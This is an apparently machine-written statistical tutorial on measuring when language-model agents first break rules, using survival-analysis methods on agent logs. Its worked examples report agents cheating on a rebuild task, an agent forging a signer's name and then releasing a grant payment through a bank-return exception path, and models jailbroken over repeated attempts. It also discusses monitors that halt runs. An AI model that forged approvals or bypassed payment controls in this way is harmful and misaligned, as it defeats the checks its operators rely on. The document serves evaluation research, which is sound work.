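# Survival and recurrent-event analysis of rule violations in language model agent logs

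## The quantities to be estimated from an agent log

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's relapse or a machine's breakdown. The same methods work on the logs of language model agents. Such an agent is a language model inside a program that lets it repeatedly call tools and read the results until it finishes a task or something stops it. A *step* is one cycle of model output and environment response, and a *run* is one attempt at one task, from the first step to the last. A *violation* is an action that breaks a stated rule, such as paying an invoice before it has been signed.

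Evaluations of rule-breaking usually report only the share of runs that contain a violation. Survival analysis uses the same runs to estimate how the risk of a violation changes as a run goes on. If the risk is concentrated in the opening steps, reviewers should focus on those steps. If it rises with length, the obvious remedy is to shorten the runs. Few studies have timed rule violations so far. Most published applications to language models time some other event, such as a failed task or a changed answer, so their methods are useful but their results are not evidence about rule-breaking.

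### What a log holds and what one share leaves out

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, its constraints, the available tools and the stopping conditions. Execution is a loop in which the model writes an output, usually calls a tool, and receives the tool's reply for use in the next step. The loop may last for a handful of calls or thousands of steps, and it stops when the agent judges that it has finished or when it reaches a step limit, timeout or cost cap. The outputs are the final submission and its grade. Logs can also include timestamps, token counts and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*).

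A complete log records every action in order, so it shows when a violation occurred. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), however, published evaluations seldom record the per-attempt data needed to estimate a hazard.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, recorded when violations occurred. Their agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch, without copying the original or using the internet. When a run grew long, the surrounding software replaced the conversation so far with a summary, a procedure called compaction. A second model judged whether each run had tried to cheat and quoted its evidence. The researchers then searched the log for each quotation and took the earliest position as the first violation. For Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of 12 violating runs broke a rule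 before the first compaction, typically within about 30 steps of a run of roughly 1,400, compared with 1 of 21 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex combined. These are small numbers from two tasks, but the share of violating runs alone would not have shown this difference in timing.

The problem is one of arithmetic, and more runs do not cure it. Suppose that half of all runs contain a violation by a limit of 20 steps, and that no run ends early. Very different risks per step produce that same half:

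| Pattern of risk | Risk per step, steps 1–10 | Risk per step, steps 11–20 | Runs with a violation by step 10 | By step 20 | By step 40, if the later risk persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.4% | 3.4% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Rising | 1.0% | 5.8% | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| Falling | 5.8% | 1.0% | 45% | 50% | 59% |

An evaluation that stops at 20 steps and reports only the share gives 50% in every row. That figure does not determine the share at 40 steps, which ranges from 59% to 85% across the rows.

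Shares are also misleading when the runs being compared differ in length. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put agents into simulated workplaces where they could complete the task only by breaking a rule. In one condition, the software pushed the agent to persist by telling it at the start to see the task through and sending it back to work, up to six times, whenever it stopped short. Persistence raised the share of runs that broke a rule in an internal document from 32.2% to 43.6%, and the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. The agents may have become more likely to break the rule at any given call, or they may only have made more calls at which they could break it. The two shares are consistent with both explanations. In half of the 439 matched pairs where the agent violated the rule only under persistence, the violation came before the software first sent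 the agent back to work, so these reminders can account for at most half of the increase.

### Hazard, risk set and survival function

To separate the rows of the table above, one needs a quantity for each step. Let T be the step of a run's first violation. The *hazard* at step t is the probability of a first violation at that step, given that the run has reached it without one:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

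The runs that satisfy the condition, those still going and still free of violations when step t begins, form the *risk set* at t. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a run is still free of violations after step t. To be clean after step 3, a run has to get through step 1, then step 2, then step 3, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

or, more compactly, S(t) = ∏ (1 − h(u)) over all steps u up to t. Ten steps at a hazard of 1% give 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90, which is why only 10% of runs in the rising row have a violation by step 10. The plain sum h(1) + … + h(t) is the *cumulative hazard*.

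Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, use the same two definitions for chatbots under pressure from a user. Their event is the first answer that departs from an initially correct one, and they follow each conversation for at most eight turns. They describe the benefit as separating whether a conversation fails from when it fails.

The hazard at each step counts only runs that have not yet had the event, a condition that is easy to overlook and changes the numbers a good deal. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a 20-step game. At each step the agent could claim a small reward immediately or wait for a larger one. The event was the early claim, which does not break a rule. In the paper's summary figures, 6.2% of runs claimed at the first step, so the hazard there is 6.2%, and 17.6% had claimed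 by the last step. Over the other 19 steps, the share still waiting fell from 93.8% to 82.4%. That is an average hazard of about 0.7% per step, roughly a ninth of the hazard at step 1, a drop that the overall figure of 17.6% does not show.

### Censoring and the run-and-step table

Real runs do not all last until a violation. A run that a step limit stops at step 20, with no violation so far, leaves the analyst with a lower bound: its first violation, had the run gone on, would have come after step 20. Statisticians call this *censoring*. The temptation is either to throw such runs away, because they contain no event, or to file them as safe. Both spoil the estimate, as a small invented data set makes plain. Eight runs have a limit of 20 steps:

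| Run | Last step in the analysis | How observation ended |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | first violation |
| B | 7 | first violation |
| C | 7 | first violation |
| D | 12 | first violation |
| E | 5 | finished the task, no violation |
| F | 9 | finished the task, no violation |
| G | 20 | reached the step limit, no violation |
| H | 20 | reached the step limit, no violation |

Each run then becomes a set of rows, one for every step up to the first violation or censoring, as in the data of Bogdanov and colleagues. One column holds 1 if the first violation happened at that step and 0 otherwise. Run A becomes three rows with the values 0, 0, 1. Run E becomes five rows of 0, and run G becomes twenty rows of 0. The table omits run A's steps after step 3 because the analysis concerns only first violations. The eight runs make 83 rows, four of which hold a 1.

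Now group the rows by step. The number of rows at a step is the size of the risk set, the sum of the column is the number of first violations, and the second divided by the first estimates the hazard:

| Step | Runs at risk at each step | First violations | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 4–5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
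| 8–9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 13–20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Run E is in the risk set at step 5, where it could have broken a rule but did not, and is out of it from step 6 on. Run D's violation at step 12 counts as one in three rather than one in eight, because only D, G and H of the eight runs were still at risk.

If the analyst deletes the four runs without a violation, the hazards at steps 3, 7 and 12 become 1/4, 2/3 and 1, and it looks as though every agent breaks a rule by step 12. If the analyst counts E and F as safe through step 20, the hazards at steps 7 and 12 fall to 2/7 and 1/5, because the denominators include runs that had already ended. Using the raw share of four in eight repeats this second mistake, because it counts run E as if it had been observed for 20 steps.

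Medical statistics uses the same method. In *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026), a study of cancer recurrence, a patient who drops out before five years contributes a term for every interval up to that point and none afterwards. Log analysis can lose this partial information when incomplete runs are removed. Dubois and colleagues list that removal among the normal steps of preparing logs and do it in their own worked example. This is reasonable for their purpose, checking whether an evaluation worked as intended, and they note that decisions about exclusion depend on the goal. But where "incomplete" includes runs cut off by a timeout or a cost cap, the filter deletes censored runs, often the longest ones.

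Keeping the censored runs is enough only if the reason a run stopped is unrelated to its risk of a violation. A fixed step limit meets that condition. Runs E and F are less clear because a finished task leaves no later step at which a violation could happen. The hazards estimated above are the same whether or not these runs meet the condition, but the interpretation of S(t) changes.

### What to fix before counting

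The table depends on decisions that can change every number in it. An analyst who makes them after seeing the results can choose the version that looks best.

**What counts as a violation.** Lee and colleagues use code to check whether a protected item in each scenario, such as a payment that lacks approval, has changed. They check both the tools' audit logs and the state of the server after the run, and count a violation if either shows a change. This is a good, strict test for a yes-or-no count. For timing, the audit logs are more useful because their entries can be placed in the sequence of actions, whereas a changed item in the final state shows only that the violation happened at some point in the run.

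The same difficulty arises with a judge model. Salle and colleagues could place the first violation in 80 of their 96 violating runs, and they left the other 16 out of the timing analysis. Such runs fit neither kind of ending in the eight-run table. Coding them as censored would be wrong, and dropping them understates the hazard. One option is to compute the hazards twice, placing the undated violations first at the earliest possible step and then at the latest, and check whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

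It helps to ask from the start for the step at which each violation occurred. Dubois and colleagues distinguish message-level signals from transcript-level signals. Their refusal detector, for example, reads whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later, so its label applies to the run as a whole. They also advise making a judge model cite the passage behind its verdict, to guard against false claims. The location of that passage in the log gives the step.

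The time to first violation depends on whether blocked attempts count. In one run that Lee and colleagues describe, a Gemma 4 12B agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had one. It tried to sign in an authorised signer's name. The tool rejected this, and the agent stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the software sent it back to work a second time, it released the money through an exception path meant for payments returned by a bank. If attempts count, the first violation is the false signature. Otherwise it is the payment, and the run stays in the risk set until then. Lee and colleagues count only completed acts, while Salle and colleagues told their judge to flag attempts whether or not they succeeded. Event times from the two studies would therefore not be comparable even if the tasks were the same.

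The choice between counting attempts and counting completed violations matters more when guard software is in use. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles rules into filters that stop a forbidden action before it executes. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, the share of runs with a violation fell from 70% to 0%. A filter guarantees that the rules it covers are never broken, so the hazard of a completed violation of those rules is zero at every step. Only a count of attempts can show whether the agent keeps trying to break them, and whether it tries more often late in a run. A study with such a filter should probably keep both counts and analyse them separately.

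The default clock is the step, since the hazard is a probability per step. Tool calls, tokens and minutes are common alternatives, and the choice can change how long a run appears to be. In the experiment on persistence, the median number of tool calls rose 1.9-fold, output tokens 2.8-fold and input tokens 3.7-fold. Input tokens presumably rose most because every later call sends a longer history back to the model. For the same reason, a hazard that is constant per step can fall when measured per input token.

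Minutes need particular care because studies measure them differently. Lee and colleagues ran their workplaces on a simulated clock that a waiting command could advance by up to four hours, so elapsed time there has little to do with the agent's work. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a benchmark built on the same temptation as the game of Bogdanov and colleagues, the "minutes" are steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the time that a human would need for the task. He argues that on one suite of research-engineering tasks the chance of failure per human minute is roughly constant, so that an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The event he studies is task failure, and his evidence is a comparison of success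 rates on short and long tasks, so a constant hazard per human minute does not establish how risk changes from step to step within a single run.

The analyst must also decide when the clock starts. Li and colleagues include only conversations whose first answer was correct, because a model cannot abandon a correct answer that it never gave. Similarly, an agent that never uses the work tools has no opportunity to break the rule. Lee and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool, so some of its clean runs reflect a failure to do the work. If the clock counts steps, these runs still enlarge the risk set and lower the hazard. They contribute no rows if it counts uses of the work tools instead.

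Some agents launch sub-agents or work in concurrent branches, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Their logs have no single order of steps, so the analyst has to impose one, for instance by the time each action reached the environment. In runs of 1,400 steps, most steps will have no violation, so it can make sense to group them into intervals. The study of cancer recurrence placed its interval boundaries at evenly spaced quantiles of the observed durations, which makes the intervals narrow where many events fall and wide where few do.

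## Kaplan–Meier curves of the time to a first violation

The eight-run log gave hazards of 1/8 at step 3, 2/6 at step 7 and 1/3 at step 12. Putting these estimates in place of the true hazards in the formula for S(t) gives an estimate of the survival function:

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − d(u)/n(u)) over all steps u up to t

Here n(u) is the number of runs at risk at step u and d(u) is the number of first violations at that step. Kaplan and Meier (1958) called this the product-limit estimate in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* and showed that it makes the observed data more likely than any other distribution does. Most statisticians call it the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

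Survival for the eight runs is 7/8 = 0.875 after step 3, 0.875 × 4/6 = 0.583 after step 7, and 0.583 × 2/3 = 0.389 after step 12. The plot is a staircase with three drops. It ends below the raw share of clean runs, 0.5, because runs E and F left the log early and count as censored, which is a questionable choice for runs that finished their tasks. The median time to a first violation is the first step at which the curve is at or below one half, here step 12. A curve that stays above one half has no median.

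If one run ends cleanly at the same step at which another breaks a rule, Kaplan and Meier treat the clean ending as slightly later, so both runs are in the risk set at that step. If the longest run ended cleanly, they leave the curve undefined after that run's last step. The curve for the eight runs therefore stops at step 20, and from step 21 on, survival could be anything from 0 to 0.389.

The estimator can also combine runs with different step limits. In an example of Kaplan and Meier's, 100 items are on test for two years and 1,000 items for only one. In the first year 70 of the small sample and 750 of the large one die, and in the second year 15 of the remaining 30 in the small sample die. One-year survival is 280 in 1,100, or 0.255. Only the small sample has data on the second year, and half of the items that entered that year survived it, so two-year survival is 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.127.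 Dropping the 250 items in the large sample that outlived their one-year test would lower the estimate to 15 in 850, or 0.018. An evaluator with a limited budget could combine 1,000 runs of 50 steps with 100 runs of 100 steps in the same way, provided that both batches use the same agent on the same kind of task.

### Greenwood's interval and the thin end of the curve

The usual measure of uncertainty is a variance formula that Kaplan and Meier credit to Major Greenwood, who published a very similar one in 1926 in a report on cancer:

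Var Ŝ(t) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × Σ d(u) / [n(u) × (n(u) − d(u))] over all steps u up to t

At step 12 the sum is 1/56 + 2/24 + 1/6 = 0.268, so the standard error is 0.389 × √0.268 = 0.20. The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table also gives an interval that most statistical software offers, which applies the same variance to log(−log Ŝ(t)) and so always stays between 0 and 1.

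| Step | Runs at risk | First violations | Survival | Simple 95% interval | Log-log 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.65 to 1.10 | 0.39 to 0.98 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.583 | 0.22 to 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.84 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.389 | −0.01 to 0.78 | 0.06 to 0.72 |

With only eight runs, the estimates are very imprecise. The second interval for the true share of runs with a violation by step 12 extends from 28% to 94%. The simple interval includes impossible values at both ends of the curve, a sign that the approximation behind it is poor there. Kaplan and Meier suggest converting the variance to an effective sample size, the number of fully observed runs that would give the same precision. At step 12 it is 5.9, so the early endings of E and F lose about two runs' worth of information.

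Both intervals rely on large-sample theory. In *Pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution with small samples*, Fay, Brittain and Proschan (2013) warn that such intervals can miss their stated coverage when there are few events or late in the curve, and they propose an alternative for these cases. A well-behaved agent will often commit few violations, so the warning applies to many agent logs even when the number of runs is large.

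Each 95% confidence interval applies to a single step. The shaded area around a curve therefore has a less than 95% probability of containing the whole true curve, although readers tend to assume the probability is 95%. In a simulation in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, with 200 subjects per sample and 1,000 repetitions, the true curve stayed within the 95% limits over the whole plotted range in only 38.8% of samples. A claim about the shape of the curve requires a simultaneous band, which is wider.

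Greenwood's formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty runs of one task provide less evidence than twenty independent runs if that task makes violations more likely. One remedy is to bootstrap by task, resampling whole tasks rather than single runs and recomputing the curve on each resampled data set.

The right-hand end of a curve is the least reliable part because few runs are still at risk there. From step 13 on, only runs G and H are at risk. If run G had broken a rule at step 18, that single violation would have lowered the curve from 0.389 to 0.194, whereas the first violation, at step 3, lowered it by only 0.125. Plots in medical journals often print the number at risk under the time axis for this reason, and plots of agent runs should do the same.

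### Reading the shape from the cumulative hazard

A survival curve is a poor guide to whether risk is rising or falling. Under a constant hazard of 3.4% per step, survival falls by 29 percentage points over the first ten steps and by 21 points over the next ten, because fewer runs are left to fail. The risk therefore looks like it is falling when it is constant.

The Nelson–Aalen estimate avoids this. It is the sum of d(u)/n(u) over all steps up to t, and it estimates the cumulative hazard. For the eight runs it is 0.125 after step 3, 0.458 after step 7 and 0.79 after step 12. Plotted against steps, it is a straight line when the hazard is flat, because every step adds the same amount. It bends upward when the hazard rises and flattens out when the hazard falls. The three patterns of risk that all produce violations in half of the runs by step 20 are easy to tell apart on this scale:

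| Pattern of risk (steps 1–10, steps 11–20) | Cumulative hazard at step 10 | At step 20 | Mean steps to first violation, capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (3.4%, 3.4%) | 0.34 | 0.68 | 14.7 |
| Rising (1.0%, 5.8%) | 0.10 | 0.68 | 16.6 |
| Falling (5.8%, 1.0%) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 13.0 |

The plot can mislead when there are few events. The eight-run estimate climbs almost in a straight line to step 12, by about 0.066 per step, and is then level to step 20. The level stretch is not evidence of a falling hazard, because only two runs were at risk over those last eight steps. The hazard over the first 12 steps was about 6% per step (four violations in 67 rows). At that hazard, there is a 37% chance that both runs would get through eight more steps without a violation.

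As Kaplan and Meier point out, stretching the time axis by any fixed increasing function merely stretches the survival curve with it, though it can make a straight cumulative hazard curved. Switching from steps to tokens can also reorder the events, and so change the survival curve itself, because tokens per step vary between runs.

### Comparing two sets of runs

An evaluator can use the log-rank test to check whether a new instruction delays first violations. The test uses every step at which a run first breaks a rule. Bland and Altman (2004), in *The logrank test*, object to comparing the proportions surviving at one chosen time because this ignores the rest of the curve. If the two conditions had the same hazard at every step, the violations at each step would divide between them roughly in proportion to the number of runs at risk in each. The test adds up the violations expected on this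 assumption for one condition and compares the total with the number observed.

Suppose the software pushed runs A, B, C and G to persist and left D, E, F and H alone. At step 3, four runs in each condition are at risk and one violation occurs, so the expected number in the pushed condition is 0.5. At step 7, three of the six runs at risk are pushed and two violations occur, so the expected number is 1. At step 12, only G is pushed among the three runs at risk and one violation occurs, so the expected number is one third. The expected total is 1.83, against three observed. The squared difference divided by its variance, 0.87, is 1.56. Under the hypothesis of no difference between conditions, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 3.84. The p-value is about 0.21, so the difference between three violating runs out of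 four and one out of four could easily be due to chance.

The log-rank test works best when one condition has the higher hazard throughout. When the hazards cross, early and late differences cancel. With 100 runs of the falling pattern and 100 of the rising one, the expected difference is about 5.6 standard errors if observation stops at step 10, but only about 1.2 if it continues to step 20, below the usual threshold of 1.96. A large log-rank p-value is therefore weak evidence that two agents have the same timing of violations, and the analyst should look at both cumulative hazards before concluding that they do.

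The *restricted mean survival time* expresses differences between survival curves in steps. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit, which equals the average time to a first violation when any longer time is counted as the limit. For the eight runs and a limit of 20, it is 12.5 steps. Kaplan and Meier, who credit the idea to J. O. Irwin, recommend it when too many items outlive the study to estimate an ordinary mean, and they advise reporting survival at the limit alongside it. It does not require one hazard to be a constant multiple of the other. It differs among the three patterns in the table, although all three have the same survival at step 20.

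### Two experiments with a delayed reward

Bogdanov and colleagues report the largest application of these tools to language model agents. They modelled their 20-step game on the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two after a wait. An agent that eats the marshmallow gets one point and ends the run, while an agent that waits until the end gets two. The event in their analysis is eating the marshmallow early, which is not a violation.

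The experiment covered eight models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Llama 3.1 8B, under 64 conditions each. The agent either worked alone or could see what other agents had done. Its instructions gave it an age (child, adult, senior or none) and an attitude to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none). It also had a tool for asking itself questions, and using the tool was either optional or required.

A run in this game ends only when the agent makes a claim or reaches the last step, so no run is censored before the last step and the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of agents still waiting. The paper reports a claim rate of 17.6%, but its counts of 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs give 16.6%. The higher figure appears to be an unweighted average of the rates for the 512 combinations of model and condition.

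The paper also gives a median time to the claim of 17 steps. This cannot be a Kaplan–Meier median, because 82.4% of agents never claimed and the pooled curve stays well above one half. It also cannot be the median among agents that did claim, as Bogdanov and colleagues describe it, because their restricted mean is 16.47 steps. If the area covers 19 steps, the agents that never claimed account for 15.7 of the 16.47. (Over 20 steps, they would account for more than the whole.) The remaining 0.8 steps come from the 17.6% that claimed, so those agents claimed at step 4.6 on average. If their median were 17, their average would be at least 8.5. Most likely the 17 is an average of the medians of the 512 combinations, with the last step used as the median wherever fewer than half of the agents claimed. An appendix table gives almost the same medians, 16.97 and 16.99, for the two social settings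 and labels them as means across cells.

To measure the effect of each condition, the researchers fitted a discrete-time hazard regression, which is a logistic regression on the run-and-step table:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each step has its own intercept α(t), so the regression does not impose a shape on the hazard. The x's are indicators for the language model and the conditions. The exponential of a coefficient β is an odds ratio, the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of a claim at any step. The odds ratio for the child persona against the adult one is 8.65, which raises a hazard of 1% about eightfold, to 8%, but a hazard of 20% less than fourfold, to 68%.

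*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, by the same three researchers, applies the same model to 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. In those runs 24.1% of agents claimed early, and 12.5% did so at the first opportunity. The odds ratios of the two studies are:

| Comparison | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona against adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
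| Senior persona against adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets against craves them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets against craves them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No stated attitude against craves them | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Compulsory self-questioning against optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Alone against seeing other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The role in the prompt matters far more than anything else, and making the agent question itself did not help in either study. The effect of company is less certain. It is absent across the eight models (p = 0.51) but present in the single-model study, where the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.73 to 0.83. The difference in that study is small, since 76.3% of isolated agents held out to the end against 75.4% of those with company. The persona effects are so strong that nearly all agents probably wait, or nearly all claim, in many conditions, so company can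 make little difference. Similarly, the odds ratio of 1.42 for compulsory self-questioning corresponds to a restricted mean of 14.5 steps, against 15.1 without it. The odds ratios alone make both effects look larger than they are.

The regression also assumes that a condition multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step, which is doubtful for these data. In the larger study's hazard plots, the child and craving personas raise the hazard especially in the first few steps. The early spike mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the personas, so differences between conditions may account for much of it. A natural extension would let a persona's effect vary with the step.

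Bogdanov and colleagues sort the models into three patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku have a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a spike in the first two or three steps, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small have an early peak and a second rise over steps 14 to 19. The other assignments are less reliable. Qwen3-235B is near-flat in one table but has an early spike in the appendix, and DeepSeek-3.1 is in the early-spike group in the text but has its own category in the table. The researchers give no numerical criterion for the grouping. For GPT-4o-mini, they labelled the reasons behind only 15 claims, from roughly ten thousand runs. So few events over 20 steps are compatible with a flat hazard and with many other shapes. The second rise in Llama and Devstral is more interesting for long agent runs, though a game with a known last step may produce end effects that are absent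 from open-ended work.

### Time to jailbreak under repeated attempts

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, timed a different event, the jailbreak, which is a reply that complies with a harmful request the model's safety training should make it refuse. Topol drew 60 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Three small models received every request up to ten times, each time in a new conversation, until a judge model rated a reply as partial or full compliance. Time is measured in attempts, and a request that the model withstood all ten times is censored.

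| Model | Jailbroken requests, of 60 | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The log-rank test shows a clear difference between Phi-3 Mini and both Llama (statistic 24.9) and Qwen (31.2), with p below 0.0001 in each case, but no significant difference between Llama and Qwen (0.49, p = 0.48). Comparisons within the categories have only 20 requests per model. On general harm, Llama had four jailbreaks and Qwen had none, a difference that Topol marks as significant (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, because it is one of nine such comparisons and the p-value is not corrected for their number.

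Topol's table lists median times to jailbreak of 2 attempts for Llama and 6 for Qwen. As in the marshmallow study, these cannot be Kaplan–Meier medians, because at least 90% of the requests to these models never succeeded. They look like medians over the successful requests only. For Phi-3 Mini, the table lists a median of 2, but survival is still 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten, so the Kaplan–Meier median lies between the sixth and tenth attempts.

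Topol describes the hazard of Phi-3 Mini as falling and those of the other two models as largely constant. The description of the other two relies on six events and four events. The fall for Phi-3 Mini is better supported, but every attempt began in a new conversation, so it must come from differences between the requests, not from the model growing more resistant with practice. For the same reason, the design cannot detect whether a model becomes less resistant under pressure within one conversation, despite the word "degradation" in the title.

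The judge is another source of error, as it disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases. False alarms accumulate in a first-event analysis because each attempt is another chance for one to occur. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of refusals would produce apparent jailbreaks for about 10% of requests after ten attempts, enough to account for all of Llama's result. Agent logs are much longer. If a judge checked each step of a 1,400-step run and wrongly flagged one step in a thousand, it would flag about three quarters of all runs that contained no violation, and the estimated hazard would look flat.

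## Runs that end before any violation

How to count a run with no violation depends on why it ended. The Kaplan–Meier calculation for the eight-run log treated runs E and F, which finished their tasks, as if a step limit had cut them off.

### Step limits, finished tasks and monitors

A step limit fixed before the runs start does not bias the hazard estimate. It stops every run at the same step, whatever the agent is doing, so it does not selectively remove riskier or safer runs. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, call this administrative censoring and consider it generally safe. Limits on tokens, money or minutes need more care because they stop different runs at different steps. An agent that keeps re-reading large files, for example, reaches a token cap in fewer steps than others. If such agents are also more likely to break rules, the cap removes risky runs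 from the risk set, and the estimated hazard at later steps is too low.

Finishing a task is a *competing event*, an ending after which a violation can no longer happen. Putter and colleagues give the example of burn patients, who may catch a staphylococcus infection in hospital or go home first. They can still catch one at home, but under completely different circumstances, so discharge ends the risk being studied, as handing in the work does for an agent. Giving up is also a competing event if the run ends there. In the persistence experiment of Lee and colleagues, stops after which the software sent the agent back to work did not end the run.

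Runs stopped by a monitor are the hardest case, because a good monitor halts the runs that are about to violate a rule. Suppose that 100 runs are still going without a violation. Ten of them have a 20% chance of a violation at the next step and the other 90 have a 1% chance, so the expected number of violations is 2.9 and the hazard is 2.9%. If the monitor first halts eight of the ten risky runs, the expected number among the remaining 92 is 1.3, and the hazard is 1.4%. That is the correct hazard for the agent working under this monitor, but it is about half the hazard of the same agent without it. Treating the eight halted runs as censored does not correct the difference, because it assumes that they were typical of the runs that continued.

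The analyst also cannot use the endings alone to check the assumption that violations and monitor stops are independent. Putter and colleagues cite a proof by Tsiatis that any data in which the two kinds of ending are related could equally have come from a process in which they are independent. If the log records the monitor's suspicion score at every step, the analyst need only assume independence among runs with the same score. In a sandbox, the evaluator can also let the monitor flag runs without stopping them, and then compare what happens to the flagged runs with what happens to the rest.

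All of this requires a log that records how each run ended, not just whether it failed. In *DetourBench* (2026), which compares an agent's actions with the fewest that a task requires, 99 of 375 runs failed. Of these, 95 used up their budget, two stopped early and two reached a wrong end state. In a study of violations, most of these failures would be censored runs. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, has more useful labels. A failed run is "budget exhausted" if it uses all 50 steps. If it stops earlier, it is a "premature stop" or "gave up", depending on how much of the task it had completed. In an analysis of time to violation, both kinds of early stop are competing events.

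### The chance of a violation when runs can finish first

The *cumulative incidence function* I(t) is the probability that a run has its first violation at or before step t, given that it may finish before it gets the chance. To have a first violation at step u, a run must still be going and clean after step u − 1 and then break a rule. Let R(t) be the probability that a run is still going and clean after step t, let c(u) be the number of runs that finish or give up at step u, and keep d(u) and n(u) for first violations and runs at risk. Then

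R̂(t) = ∏ (1 − [d(u) + c(u)] / n(u)) over all steps u up to t

Î(t) = Σ R̂(u − 1) × d(u)/n(u) over all steps u up to t

This is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, after the two statisticians who published it in 1978. For the eight runs it gives:

| Step | What happens | Runs at risk | Still going and clean before the step | Added chance of a violation | Chance of a violation so far | Chance of a clean finish so far |
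|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A breaks a rule | 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 × 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5 | E finishes | 7 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 7 | B and C break a rule | 6 | 0.750 | 0.750 × 2/6 = 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 9 | F finishes | 4 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 12 | D breaks a rule | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

By step 20, the estimated chance of a violation is 0.50 and the chance of a clean finish is 0.25. The remaining 0.25 is the share of runs still going. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.61. Both calculations use the same hazards of 1/8, 2/6 and 1/3, but they weight them differently because the Kaplan–Meier curve does not fall when a run finishes cleanly. At step 12, the Kaplan–Meier calculation multiplies the hazard of 1/3 by 0.583, although only three of the eight runs, or 0.375, were still at risk.

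An operator who wants to know what share of runs like these will contain a violation by step 20 should use 0.50. The 0.61 is the share one would see if no run could finish before step 20 and E and F had continued with the same risk as the runs that did continue. That figure might matter to someone who plans to give the agent longer tasks, but the assumption about E and F is a guess. An evaluator who wants to know whether risk rises during a run should look at the hazards rather than either number. The cumulative incidence curve flattens as runs finish, even if the risk in the remaining runs stays the same.

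The 0.50 is also the raw share of runs with a violation, four in eight. That share is misleading as an estimate of the risk for a run that lasts 20 steps, but it correctly estimates the proportion of runs that break a rule by then. Putter and colleagues point out that the cumulative incidence always reduces to a simple proportion when there are competing events and no censoring. Here the only censored runs are G and H, at the very end. If a step limit of 9 had cut off run F instead, the Aalen–Johansen estimate would be 0.54, above the raw share of 0.50 and below the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.61. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019), a study plan for side effects in drug trials, explains that the raw proportion accounts for competing events but not censoring, one minus Kaplan–Meier accounts for censoring but not competing events, and Aalen–Johansen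 accounts for both.

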